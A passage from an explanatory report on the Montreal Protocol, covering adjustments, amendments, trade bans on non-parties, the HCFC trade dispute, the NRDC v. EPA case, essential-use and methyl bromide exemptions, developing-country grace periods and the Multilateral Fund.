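| Beijing, 1999 | 2000 | End dates for developed countries' production to supply Article 5 parties: 2010 for CFCs and halons, 2015 for methyl bromide | No new finding about harm; the old allowance had no end date |
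| Montreal, 2007 | 2008 | HCFCs: end date moved from 2030 to 2020 in developed countries and from 2040 to 2030 for Article 5 parties | The 2006 assessments named HCFC-22 among the main current causes of depletion; TEAP recommended a faster phase-out |
| Quito, 2018 | 21 June 2019 | HCFCs: more permitted uses after the phase-out date | TEAP found a continuing need in fire protection and a few small uses |

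Five of the seven rounds fell in the first ten years. After that, the parties had few dates left to bring forward for the older chemicals, and they argued instead about exemptions, funding and new substances.

The Beijing round shows that the parties can also use adjustments to close gaps. Developed countries had to stop making CFCs for their own use in 1996, but they could still produce up to 15% of their 1986 output indefinitely to meet the basic needs of developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also reproduces the later texts, gives the schedule that replaced this allowance. It limited production for this purpose to 80% of the 1995–97 average in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and zero in 2010.

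### CFCs, from half to zero

In 1987 the parties agreed only to halve CFC use by 1998. In 1990 they replaced that target with a full phase-out by 2000 and promised to revisit the issue in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule" (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). In 1992 they moved the phase-out date up to 1996.

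For a developed country, the three schedules allowed the following levels of consumption, as shares of the 1986 level:

| Year | 1987 treaty | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100%, then 80% from July | 100% | 100% |
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 15% | 0 |
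| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under the original treaty, the hypothetical country with a baseline of 1,180 ODP-tonnes could have consumed 5,133 ODP-tonnes from 1994 to 1999. The London schedule reduced that total to 2,891 and the Copenhagen schedule to 590, about a ninth of the original figure. The total matters more than the level in any single year because CFCs stay in the air for so long.

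Halving CFC use would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine. Once the scientific panel had firmly linked Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine and bromine, a government could no longer defend a permanent 50% allowance as a cautious first step. Limits were tightened partly because of this evidence and partly because chemical companies had substitutes close to market, several of them HCFCs.

The Copenhagen adjustments also left industry very little time. They came into force on 22 September 1993, and the 75% cut began on 1 January 1994. Companies had known the dates since the November 1992 meeting, so in practice they had about 13 months' warning. The parties softened the zero limits by allowing exemptions for uses they agreed were essential.

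### HCFCs in 2007

By the 2000s HCFCs, the substitutes for CFCs, had become a problem themselves. Their production and use in China and India were growing much as those of CFCs once had elsewhere. Existing rules did not require developing countries to freeze their HCFC consumption until 2016, at whatever level it had reached in 2015, or to cut it until 2040. Developing countries strongly opposed a faster phase-out when it was first proposed around 2001, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

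Nine countries had filed six proposals well before the September 2007 meeting, according to *HCFC Phase-out* (2007), a briefing by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency. Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius and the United States each filed one, Argentina and Brazil filed one jointly, and Iceland, Norway and Switzerland jointly filed another.

Climate was one of the main arguments for a faster HCFC phase-out. HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and the US delegation said phasing them out faster would do more for the climate than existing measures under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. Some delegates suspected Washington of wanting a climate success outside the UN climate talks. The European Community, supported by India and Indonesia, replied that those talks were the right place to deal with the warming effect. Kuwait called a faster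 phase-out unrealistic given the pace of building in Asia and the lack of alternative technologies, and Japan thought stopping leaks might achieve as much.

China, the largest producer, had been the main opponent. It gave way in return for commitments on funding and access to alternatives. Negotiators settled the numbers behind closed doors on the last evening by trading a later baseline for deeper cuts in developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007) contains the new limits:

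| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, consumption | Cuts of 65% by 2010, 90% by 2015 and 99.5% by 2020; zero by 2030 | Cuts of 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015; zero by 2020, except 0.5% a year for servicing until 2030 |
| Developed countries, production | Freeze from 2004 | Same steps as consumption |
| Article 5 parties, consumption | Freeze in 2016; zero by 2040 | Freeze in 2013; cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025; zero by 2030, except an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |
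| Article 5 parties, production | Freeze in 2016 | Same steps as consumption |

For consumption in developed countries, the deal's only real change was a deeper cut in 2010. These countries already had to reduce consumption to 0.5% by 2020, for servicing old equipment only, and the new schedule kept that limit. Accounts of the deal usually say that it brought the phase-out forward by ten years, which overstates its effect on their consumption. Developing countries took on far more, since they exchanged a distant freeze for a series of cuts, and producers everywhere now had to close plants instead of holding output steady.

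A developing country with a baseline of 1,000 ODP-tonnes can consume 900 a year from 2015, 650 from 2020 and 325 from 2025. Between 2030 and 2040 it has 250 ODP-tonnes in total for servicing old refrigerators and air conditioners, and it may use more in one year and less in another.

The baseline was the average of 2009 and 2010, both still in the future. The United States had suggested 2008 and 2009. If a country's use was growing by 10% a year, moving the baseline one year later raised every subsequent ceiling by 10%. Because the baseline years were still to come, a country could also raise its ceilings by using more before the limits applied. Negotiators accepted this flaw to get the larger percentage cuts.

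Estimates of the climate gain differed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported figures of 18 to 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* put it at 16 billion through 2040. A week after the deal, President George W. Bush said it would "dramatically reduce greenhouse gas emissions", according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*. TEAP's experts warned that the savings depended on replacing HCFCs with alternatives that had a low warming effect, and environmental groups pointed out that HFCs, the obvious substitutes, could be worse than the gases they replaced.

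The parties dealt with this risk only in an accompanying decision, *Decision XIX/6* (Ozone Secretariat, 2007), not in the adjustment itself. They encouraged governments to choose climate-friendly alternatives and told the treaty's fund to give such projects priority. They also promised "stable and sufficient" funding in that decision. Argentina and Brazil had wanted a legal link between the money and the cuts, but developing countries got a binding schedule and a separate political commitment to pay for it.

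### Adjustments that loosened a limit

Paragraph 9 does not require adjustments to tighten limits, and the 2018 round relaxed one. Under the 2007 rules, developed countries could use their last 0.5% of HCFCs after 2020 only to service existing refrigeration and air conditioning. TEAP reported that some users would still need HCFCs for other purposes. In a decision published by InforMEA, the parties therefore permitted three more uses: servicing existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. They gave Article 5 parties the same flexibility for the period after 2030.

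The 0.5% allowance did not grow, so the three uses have to share it with refrigeration. A new, more open-ended clause also lets the parties approve extra production or consumption for essential uses. They had agreed in 2007 to review later whether such exemptions were needed. If adjustments could only tighten limits, the parties would have had to choose in 2018 between grounding some rocket programmes and ignoring the rule.

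The 1990 London adjustment also accidentally loosened one limit slightly. The original treaty required a 20% cut in CFCs from July 1993. The London schedule removed that step and had no cut before 1995, in exchange for much deeper cuts later. Copenhagen then imposed a 75% cut from January 1994, so only the second half of 1993 had a weaker limit than under the 1987 treaty. London also allowed 150% of the 1986 level between July 1991 and December 1992, but this did not relax the limit, because the period lasted 18 months and the yearly rate stayed the same.

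The 1995 round is harder to classify as tightening or relaxing the limits. The parties let developing countries apply their ten-year delay to the London schedule for CFCs, which gave them until 2010 instead of the 2006 deadline that the Copenhagen schedule would have produced. But the Copenhagen dates were pending a review and had never taken effect for those countries, so the parties' decision not to tighten the limit wasn't strictly a relaxation.

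### Binding states that disagree

The obvious objection to adjustments is that treaties rest on consent, yet an adjustment can bind a government that voted against it and never put it before its parliament. This hasn't happened so far because the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but the rules allow it.

Defenders reply that each state consented in advance. By ratifying the Protocol, it accepted paragraph 9 and its voting rule, so it cannot complain when limits are changed under that rule. This argument is stronger here than it would be for a general power to make rules, because an adjustment can only affect chemicals whose control the state has already accepted. The strictest limit on a chemical is zero, and the 1987 preamble named elimination as the final aim. A government could therefore work out the worst case before it joined, but not when it would happen.

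A state can also leave the Protocol. Under Article 19, a party may give notice once it has been subject to the controls for four years, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. A party that had met the four-year requirement and gave notice on 21 September 2007, the day of the HCFC deal, would have left 15 months before the first new cut.

The right to leave protects a party less than it appears to, because the party cannot reject one adjustment and keep the rest of the treaty. If it left, it would also face the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government that objects to a new limit within 90 days is exempt from that limit and remains a member. This rule gives more weight to each government's consent, but it allows the countries with the most at stake to exempt themselves. The gases controlled by the Montreal Protocol mix through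 the whole atmosphere, so letting the largest producers opt out would have defeated the treaty's purpose.

### The American court case

Whether an international meeting can make law inside a country is a separate question, which the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned an exemption decision, which is easy to confuse with an adjustment because the parties adopt both at the same kind of meeting.

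The 1997 adjustment banned most production and use of methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties granted the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, of which 7,659 could come from new production. They added that governments should take existing stocks into account and keep the quantity as low as feasible. EPA then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA had not subtracted the stockpile, which seemed to be at least as large as the US allocation for the year.

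The court accepted that the group had a right to sue. The government's expert put the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 129,000 per person, enough to expect a few cases among the group's nearly half a million members. But the group lost on the main question. US law required EPA to act consistently with the Protocol, and the judges held that the parties' later decisions on exemptions were not part of the Protocol. They described the exemption clause as an "agreement to agree" and decisions under it as political commitments that other governments would have to enforce through negotiation.

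The judges gave a constitutional reason for this reading. If US courts could enforce such decisions, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. Within a week, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, noted how much attention this suggestion was attracting.

Adjustments have a different legal position from exemption decisions, although the same worry could apply to them. Under paragraph 9, adjustments bind all parties, but the D.C. Circuit found no comparable wording for exemption decisions. Congress had also defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments, and both sides in the case agreed that the exemption decisions did not qualify as adjustments. The court treated the 1997 adjustment as the source of the methyl bromide ban without questioning it. It did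 not have to decide whether Congress may promise to follow future adjustments.

Congress had avoided making that promise for methyl bromide. In 1998 it told EPA to follow a phase-out schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". The schedule in effect on that date included the 1997 adjustment, which had come into force in June 1998. If the parties had later brought the 2005 deadline forward again, the treaty would have obliged the United States to make the faster cut, but EPA would probably have needed a new act of Congress to impose it.

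## Amendments and trade bans: adding new chemicals

An adjustment can lower a chemical's limit to zero, but only if the treaty already limits that chemical. A factory can make any amount of an ozone-destroying solvent that no annex lists without breaking any rule. To control that solvent, the parties have to amend the treaty under paragraph 10 of Article 2.

Paragraph 10 lets the parties decide which chemicals to add to or remove from an annex, and which controls and dates to apply. In 1987, a clause in it also made such a decision effective once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The London Amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, deleted that clause, so a vote alone cannot now bring a new chemical under control.

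### How an amendment becomes binding

Paragraph 10 borrows its procedure from the Vienna Convention. The steps, in UNEP's *Article 9*, are:

1. Any party may propose an amendment, taking account of the relevant science and technology.
2. The Secretariat sends the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties seek consensus and, as a last resort, may adopt the amendment by two-thirds of the votes cast.
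4. The depositary submits it to every party for ratification.
5. It enters into force 90 days after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties have ratified, unless the parties have set another threshold, and then binds only those that ratified.
6. Every later state becomes bound 90 days after its own ratification.

The vote in step 3 is slightly easier to win than a vote on an adjustment, because it doesn't require separate majorities of developing and developed countries. An outvoted government can decline to ratify the amendment.

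Step 5 is the slow one. The parties recognized this by 1990, when they recommended reviewing Article 9 to speed up amendments, according to UNEP's *Decision II/16*. The two-thirds rule is still there, but the parties avoid it by writing a threshold of only 20 ratifications into each amendment.

On 1 November 2003, 166 parties had ratified the London Amendment, 154 the Copenhagen, 107 the Montreal and 57 the Beijing, according to UNEP's *Decision XV/1* (2003). The Protocol therefore had at least 166 parties, so the default two-thirds rule would have required at least 111 ratifications. Under that rule, neither the Montreal nor the Beijing Amendment would have been in force, although the Montreal Amendment was already six years old.

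### The four amendments before Kigali

| Amendment | Main additions | Adoption to entry into force | Adoption to universal ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; a fund for developing countries | 25 months (August 1992) | 22 years (October 2012) |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Limits on HCFC consumption; methyl bromide; hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs), a little-used group containing bromine | 19 months (June 1994) | At most 21 years (by October 2013) |
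| Montreal, September 1997 | No new chemicals; import and export licences; a ban on methyl bromide trade with non-parties | 26 months (November 1999) | 16 to 17 years (between October 2013 and November 2014) |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Bromochloromethane, used in fire extinguishers; limits on HCFC production; a ban on HCFC trade with non-parties | 27 months (February 2002) | 15 years (December 2014) |

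The London dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, and the other entry dates from Taiwan's National Development Council's *Status of Ratification* (2014). The ranges for Copenhagen and Montreal are derived from two of the parties' yearly stocktakes, UNEP's *Decision XXV/1* (2013) and *Decision XXVI/1* (2014). Mauritania ratified the Beijing Amendment on 4 December 2014, fifteen years and a day after its adoption. With that, all 197 parties at the time had ratified all four amendments, according to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Celebrates Landmark Achievement with Universal Ratification of All Amendments* (2014).

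The last column overstates the delay. Many of the late ratifiers used little of the chemicals, and South Sudan, the last to accept the London Amendment, became independent only in 2011. The two years or so before entry into force are a fairer measure, but even a delay of that length could matter. The ban on bromochloromethane was supposed to start on 1 January 2002, but the Beijing Amendment was not yet in force.

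HCFCs show how long the parties could take to bring one group of chemicals fully under control. The London Amendment listed 34 of them as "transitional substances" that governments had to report but not limit. The parties added limits on consumption in 1992 and on production in 1999.

### Five versions of one treaty

While ratifications trickled in, different states were living under different treaties. The parties kept this within bounds by fixing the order in which a state can ratify. The Kigali Amendment, for instance, which UNEP's *Annex I* reproduces, is open only to states that have ratified Beijing, and the earlier amendments have similar rules. If states could pick freely among four amendments, there would be 16 possible combinations. A fixed order allows five. By subtraction, the parties in November 2003 fell into these groups:

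| Latest amendment ratified | Parties |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 57 |
| Montreal | 50 |
| Copenhagen | 47 |
| London | 12 |
| None | All the rest |

The same conduct could then be a breach in one country and lawful in another. In 2002 Nicaragua and Cameroon used more methyl bromide than their baselines allowed, and the Secretariat listed both for potential non-compliance. Russia used 46 ODP-tonnes against a baseline of zero, but the Secretariat noted in UNEP's *Parties that have filed a request to make use of Article 4* (2003) that methyl bromide was not yet a controlled chemical there because Russia had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment.

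### Trade with outsiders

Article 4 gives governments a reason to keep up with the amendments. It tells parties how to treat states outside the treaty. The 1987 text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, already contained most of the following rules:

1. Parties may not import controlled chemicals from a non-party.
2. Parties may not export controlled chemicals to a non-party. In 1987 this applied only to developing countries, and the London Amendment extended it to everyone from 1993.
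3. Parties draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A party that objects to the list is exempt from it.
4. Parties discourage exports of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and offer no new subsidies, credit or insurance for exports that would help a non-party to produce them.

The parties promised only to study whether it was feasible to ban products made with a controlled chemical but not containing it, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. An accounting rule supports the export ban. Since 1993 a party has not been allowed to subtract exports to non-parties when it calculates its consumption, so every tonne sold to a non-party uses up some of the exporting party's allowance.

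Suppose a country makes refrigerators but no CFCs. If the parties produce 30% of the world's CFCs, the country can stay out and buy from the producers of the other 70%. If the parties produce 95%, it has to compete with every other outsider for the remaining 5%. It could build its own CFC plant, but without foreign technology or export credit, and it could not sell the refrigerators to any party that applied the product ban. The disadvantages of staying out therefore grow with each producer that joins. A country with a large home market and its own chemical industry, such as China or India, has less to fear.

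The London Amendment added paragraph 9 to Article 4. Under this paragraph, a "State not party to this Protocol" includes, for each chemical, any state that has not accepted "the control measures in effect" for it. A government can therefore be a party for CFCs and a non-party for methyl bromide. This kept the threat of trade bans from fading as the list of chemicals grew, because joining the original Protocol was not enough to escape it. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) apply the same idea in domestic law by defining a party for HFCs as a party to the Kigali Amendment.

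The parties still have to write a trade ban for each new group. The current text, which UNEP publishes under the same title, and the amendments' dates give this sequence:

| Group | Import ban in effect | Years since parties adopted the first limits |
|---|---|---|
| First CFCs and halons | January 1990 | 2 |
| London chemicals | By August 1993 | 3 |
| HBFCs | By June 1995 | 3 |
| Methyl bromide | By November 2000 | 8 |
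| Bromochloromethane | By February 2003 | 3 |
| HCFCs | January 2004 | 11 |
| HFCs | January 2033 | 16 |

The parties waited longest to ban trade in HCFCs and HFCs, the chemicals they relied on as substitutes. The HFC trade ban depended on at least 70 ratifications of the Kigali Amendment, which it received years ago.

### Who counted as a "State not party"

The chemical-by-chemical definition was clear when a single amendment set all the limits on a chemical, but the limits on HCFCs came from two. The Copenhagen Amendment limited consumption, while the Beijing Amendment limited production and added a trade ban due on 1 January 2004. A state that had ratified Copenhagen but not Beijing might or might not count as a party for HCFCs, depending on what "the control measures in effect" meant.

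UNEP's *Proposal by the Coordinator of the Contact Group* (2003) lists five readings. Several governments had set out their views in UNEP's *Informations communiquées par les Parties sur les incidences de l'entrée en vigueur* (2003):

| Reading | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Ratifying Copenhagen is enough | Brazil, Japan, South Korea |
| A state needs both amendments | European Community and its members |
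| A state that only uses HCFCs needs Copenhagen; one that also makes them needs both | United States |
| Copenhagen is enough to import HCFCs, but a producer needs Beijing to export them | Argentina |
| Developing countries cannot be outsiders before 2016, because no HCFC limits apply to them until then | Argentina, alongside the previous reading |

A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of a chemical and exports all of it has a consumption of zero, so limits on production were worth adding to limits on consumption. South Korea argued that limits on consumption already covered both, because consumption includes production by definition, but this is wrong for exporters.

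The Europeans' better argument was that states could evade the trade ban. A state that had ratified the Beijing Amendment could sell HCFCs to one that had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment, which could resell them to one that had ratified neither. Argentina answered that treating a state that had ratified one amendment as harshly as a state that had ratified neither was disproportionate and removed any extra reason to ratify Copenhagen.

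Under the European Community's reading, the 57 parties to the Beijing Amendment would have had to stop trading HCFCs with all other countries, including about 25 developed countries that had not yet ratified it. If the parties failed to agree, each state that had ratified the amendment would have to decide for itself which countries it could trade with, and the American coordinator warned of uncertain markets and legal disputes. By late October, 20 governments had asked for an exemption, including Greece, even though the European Community, of which it was a member, was arguing for the strictest reading.

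The parties settled the matter in November, seven weeks before the ban. Under UNEP's *Decision XV/3*, developing countries would not count as outsiders until 2016, while all other states had to ratify both the Copenhagen and Beijing amendments. A developed country that had not ratified both could avoid the ban until the end of the parties' 2005 meeting if it declared by 31 March 2004 that it intended to ratify Beijing, certified that it was complying with the protocol as amended in Copenhagen, and submitted its data.

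The compromise lasted only until the next change in the limits. The 2007 adjustment moved the developing countries' HCFC freeze from 2016 to 2013, so the parties also had to replace the date in their definition, which they did in UNEP's *Decision XX/9*. The fast route for changing limits thus also brought forward the start of a trade ban on states that had not ratified an amendment.

### Whether the threat drove ratification

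Trade bans arguably pushed governments to ratify amendments, because those that might otherwise have delayed for years could lose suppliers and customers if they missed a set date.

An internal Hong Kong government paper (1993) provides direct evidence of this motive. Officials wanted Britain to extend the London Amendment to the territory "in order to avoid trade restrictions". Hong Kong had been meeting the amendment's obligations since 1991, so the threat of restrictions changed its legal status but not its use of chemicals. Britain's extension took effect in September 1993, the month after the deadline for banning trade in the London chemicals. Hong Kong had avoided the ban in the meantime by submitting data to show that it complied.

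Ratification dates in the Dutch Treaty Database also fit the argument. Ratifications of the London Amendment peaked as the trade ban approached, as expected if the threat of the ban prompted parties to ratify. Counting from August to August, 25 parties ratified in the year before the amendment entered into force, 37 in the following year, and 24 and 12 in the two years after that.

Several other causes could also explain the timing. Parliaments often need two or three years to approve a treaty, and most of the 37 were developing countries, which stood to gain from the new fund. The Beijing Amendment, which carried a trade threat but created no fund, offers a rough comparison. It had 57 ratifications after almost four years, two months before its HCFC ban. The London Amendment had 67 after three years, when the Protocol had fewer members. The fund may have mattered at least as much as the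 trade threat, although confusion over who would face the HCFC ban probably weakened Beijing's threat.

The threat did at least get governments' attention. The Secretariat wrote to all parties about the HCFC ban in August 2003. Of the 20 that asked for an exemption in the next two months, 17 were recorded as already working on ratifying the Beijing Amendment. Some had surely started before the letter arrived, but the November decision then required parties that wanted more time to declare that they intended to ratify.

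### The objection from trade law

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to treat goods from all other members alike and, with some exceptions, not to ban imports. But Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol requires parties to refuse a chemical from one country while accepting the identical chemical from another, depending on which treaties each country has ratified. To a trade lawyer, this looks like coercion of states that never consented.

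Defenders of the trade bans point to Article XX of GATT, which permits measures to protect health or conserve natural resources as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions. They add that Article 4 of the Protocol lets non-parties keep trading if the Meeting of the Parties finds that they fully comply with the limits. On this view, the bans discriminate based on a country's conduct, so a compliant outsider like Hong Kong would not face them.

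That reply is good but incomplete. The parties decide whether an outsider complies, and the outsider has no vote. It must also comply with Article 4, so to escape the boycott it has to boycott other non-parties. The exemption clause refers to the ordinary limits without mentioning the later deadlines for developing countries, and Hong Kong's officials understood that they had to meet the developed-country schedule. A poor country could therefore face stricter limits outside the treaty than inside it, which makes joining more attractive but is hard to reconcile with equal treatment.

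Trade institutions have shown little interest in contesting these bans. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* calls the two treaties "major milestones in international environmental law", and no government has challenged an Article 4 ban in a WTO dispute. Almost every state has joined the Protocol, so hardly any has a grievance. If a challenge ever comes, it may be over HFCs after 2033. A state that has not ratified the Kigali Amendment by then will have accepted the definition of a non-party when it ratified the London Amendment, but not the HFC ban itself.

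## Exemptions, grace periods and funding

Trade bans made it costly for governments to stay outside the treaty, but some governments inside it could not keep up as deadlines moved earlier. To help them, the parties allowed exemptions for particular uses, gave developing countries later dates and money, and used a fairly lenient procedure for missed targets. The exemptions and later dates temporarily allowed more emissions of the chemicals, but they also gave governments less reason to block or ignore tighter limits.

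### Essential uses and CFC inhalers

When the parties brought the phase-out dates forward in Copenhagen in 1992, they also set a test for exceptions in Decision IV/25. A use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if there is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A country may make or import new material for an essential use only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing stocks and recycled material cannot meet the need.

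Only governments can apply for an exemption. A manufacturer has to ask its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. A committee of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) then checks the nomination against the exemption criteria and recommends a quantity, and the parties decide at their yearly meeting. The exemption normally covers a specific tonnage for a specific year, so a government that still needs the chemical afterwards has to apply again.

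When several governments asked for newly produced halons for 1994, the first year of the halon ban in developed countries, the parties applied the test and refused every request. They found that most uses had alternatives and that halon recovered from old fire-extinguishing systems could supply the rest.

The case for exempting CFC inhalers was much stronger. Metered-dose inhalers spray asthma drugs into the lungs, and in the early 1990s nearly all of them used CFCs as the propellant. Changing the propellant required new valves and seals, a reformulated drug, toxicity tests, clinical trials and approval by medicines regulators in every country where the inhaler was sold. Dry-powder inhalers already existed but did not suit every patient. From 1996, when developed countries had to stop using CFCs, the parties approved several thousand tonnes of CFCs a year for inhalers.

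A salbutamol inhaler using HFC-134a reached the market in the mid-1990s, and the parties then had to decide how many replacements were enough to make CFC inhalers no longer essential. A manufacturer could consider any CFC inhaler with loyal patients essential. The parties narrowed the exemption gradually, deciding in 2000 that new CFC inhalers approved after that year would not normally qualify. In 2003 they told governments that wanted more CFCs to produce a plan for ending the use of CFC salbutamol inhalers. The United States stopped sales of those inhalers at the end of 2008. Developing countries reached their own CFC deadline in 2010, and some then applied for exemptions. The last exemptions, for China and Russia, ended in the mid-2010s.

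Among privately insured Americans, the average out-of-pocket cost of a salbutamol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the 2008 ban, according to Anupam Jena and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2015), because patented HFC products had replaced cheap generics. The propellant HFC-134a also warms the climate, so companies are now changing propellants a second time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the first inhaler using HFO-1234ze(E), a propellant with a much lower warming effect, is on sale in Britain.

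Aircraft may provide the next large case. They still use halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds, and airlines depend on recycled stocks. TEAP's fire committee expects those stocks to run out around 2035, give or take four years, although aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least 50 years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports in *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition* (2026) that airline representatives have said they intend to seek an essential-use exemption. The committee has suggested that the parties consider changing the application process, and India wants it simplified. The agency opposes any change now and warns that an exemption could lock in more than 60 years of halon use.

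The inhaler companies were already testing substitutes when they received their exemptions, but the aviation industry has been reluctant to commit to 2-BTP, a leading alternative to halon, until it knows whether regulators will restrict it as one of the long-lasting fluorine compounds known as PFAS. If the parties grant an exemption for new halon, they have good reason to require a plan with dates, as they did for salbutamol.

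### Critical uses of methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers inject into the soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting. The parties adopted the test for exempting its critical uses in 1997, at the same meeting where they moved the ban in developed countries forward to 2005, so the looser rule was part of the bargain for the earlier date.

This test is easier to pass than the one for inhalers because it depends on market disruption. A government does not have to show that anyone's health is at risk or that strawberries would become unavailable, but it must show that it is trying to develop alternatives and get them approved.

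The United States was by far the largest applicant, mainly for strawberries, tomatoes and other fruit and vegetables. Its baseline was about 25,500 tonnes, the amount it used in 1991. These are approximate figures for selected years:

| Year | Tonnes requested | Tonnes the parties authorised | Authorised, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,750 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2006 | 9,390 | 8,080 | 32% |
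| 2008 | 6,420 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2010 | 3,300 | 3,230 | 13% |
| 2013 | 690 | 560 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 1% |

The 2005 figure allowed American growers to use more in the first year of the ban than the treaty's limit had permitted the year before. That limit, which applied to developed countries in 2003 and 2004, was 30% of their 1991 level. The parties kept new production for 2005 to 7,659 tonnes, exactly 30% of the baseline, and the rest had to come from stocks, so the limit on American production stayed the same when the ban began.

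Critics charged that the exemptions spared growers from adopting substitutes that were already available. Growers in Spain and Italy faced similar pests and were moving to other fumigants, mainly mixtures of 1,3-dichloropropene and chloropicrin, and the European Union ended its critical uses after 2008. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argued that the market-disruption test let the United States put the profits of California's strawberry industry ahead of protecting the ozone layer. The large American stockpile at issue in *NRDC v. EPA* strengthened critics' suspicions.

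The growers also had reasonable arguments. California limited the use of one substitute, 1,3-dichloropropene, in each district because of concerns about cancer, so it might be unavailable to a Californian farmer even though a Spanish one could buy it freely. Mexican growers, who sold to the same supermarkets, could lawfully use methyl bromide until 2015. American regulators approved another substitute, methyl iodide, which does little harm to ozone, but its maker withdrew it from the US market in 2012 after protests over its toxicity.

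These arguments justify some exemptions, but probably not the amounts requested. In most years the parties authorised less methyl bromide than the United States asked for, and the need shrank quickly once growers had to keep proving it. Growers switched to other fumigants and reduced the amount of methyl bromide they used by covering fields with plastic that let less of it escape. The last American exemption for growing crops was for 2016, but Canada was still seeking an exemption in 2024.

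The parties authorised roughly 42,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for the United States over 12 years, about what the country used in 20 months at its 1991 rate. The gas lasts less than a year in the atmosphere, so the damage declined soon after use did. Being as lenient with a gas as long-lived as CFC-12 would have been a far more serious mistake.

Much of the reduction in exempted use came from the exemptions expiring each year. By contrast, the exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment use, which covers fumigating traded goods against pests, has no tonnage limit, end date or yearly application. In July 2026 TEAP's methyl bromide committee reported that concentrations of the gas had stopped falling because these uses continue despite effective alternatives. New Zealand and China have cut their consumption sharply over the past decade, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs.

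The comparison is imperfect because a pest missed at a port can do more damage than the loss of part of a crop, and some importing countries require methyl bromide. But Californian strawberry growers had to justify their use to other governments every year, while Indian exporters face no such deadline. If a rule allows its limit to be loosened, it is safer for the looser limit to expire unless it is renewed.

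### Later dates for developing countries

Article 5 gives developing countries a general delay instead of an exemption for each use. They had to freeze CFC consumption in July 1999 at their 1995–97 average, then cut it by 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 and 100% in 2010, 14 years after developed countries.

One argument for the delay was fairness, since rich countries had released most of the gas and poorer ones were only beginning to buy refrigerators. The delay also meant that companies in rich countries had to develop and test substitutes first, so a factory in Thailand or Egypt could later buy equipment that already worked.

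The grace period for developing countries let their CFC use grow and created a price gap. In the mid-1990s CFCs were cheap and legal in much of the world but scarce in the United States and Europe, where millions of old car air conditioners still needed them. Smugglers brought them in, often labelled as recycled gas. A shorter grace period would have reduced the opportunity for smuggling, but it might also have kept large developing countries out of the treaty.

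In 1990, the parties linked these deadlines to funding. Under Article 5, as amended in London, a developing country's capacity to comply "will depend upon" effective funding and the transfer of technology. If a country has done everything practicable and still cannot comply because that help is inadequate, it can notify the Secretariat. The parties must decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then nobody can invoke the non-compliance procedure against the country. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed to these terms. For HFCs, the parties again gave developing countries later deadlines, with the latest for a group that includes several very hot countries.

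### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The money comes through the Multilateral Fund, which the parties also created in London. Developed countries pay into it, broadly in proportion to their assessed contributions to the United Nations. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves projects, and the World Bank, UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the UN Industrial Development Organization carry out most of them. By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency.

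The treaty says that the Fund shall meet "all agreed incremental costs". An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, compared with what a company or government would have spent anyway. Take an invented factory that has to stop using CFCs in its refrigerators:

- It spends $500,000 on new pumps, gas detectors and worker training.
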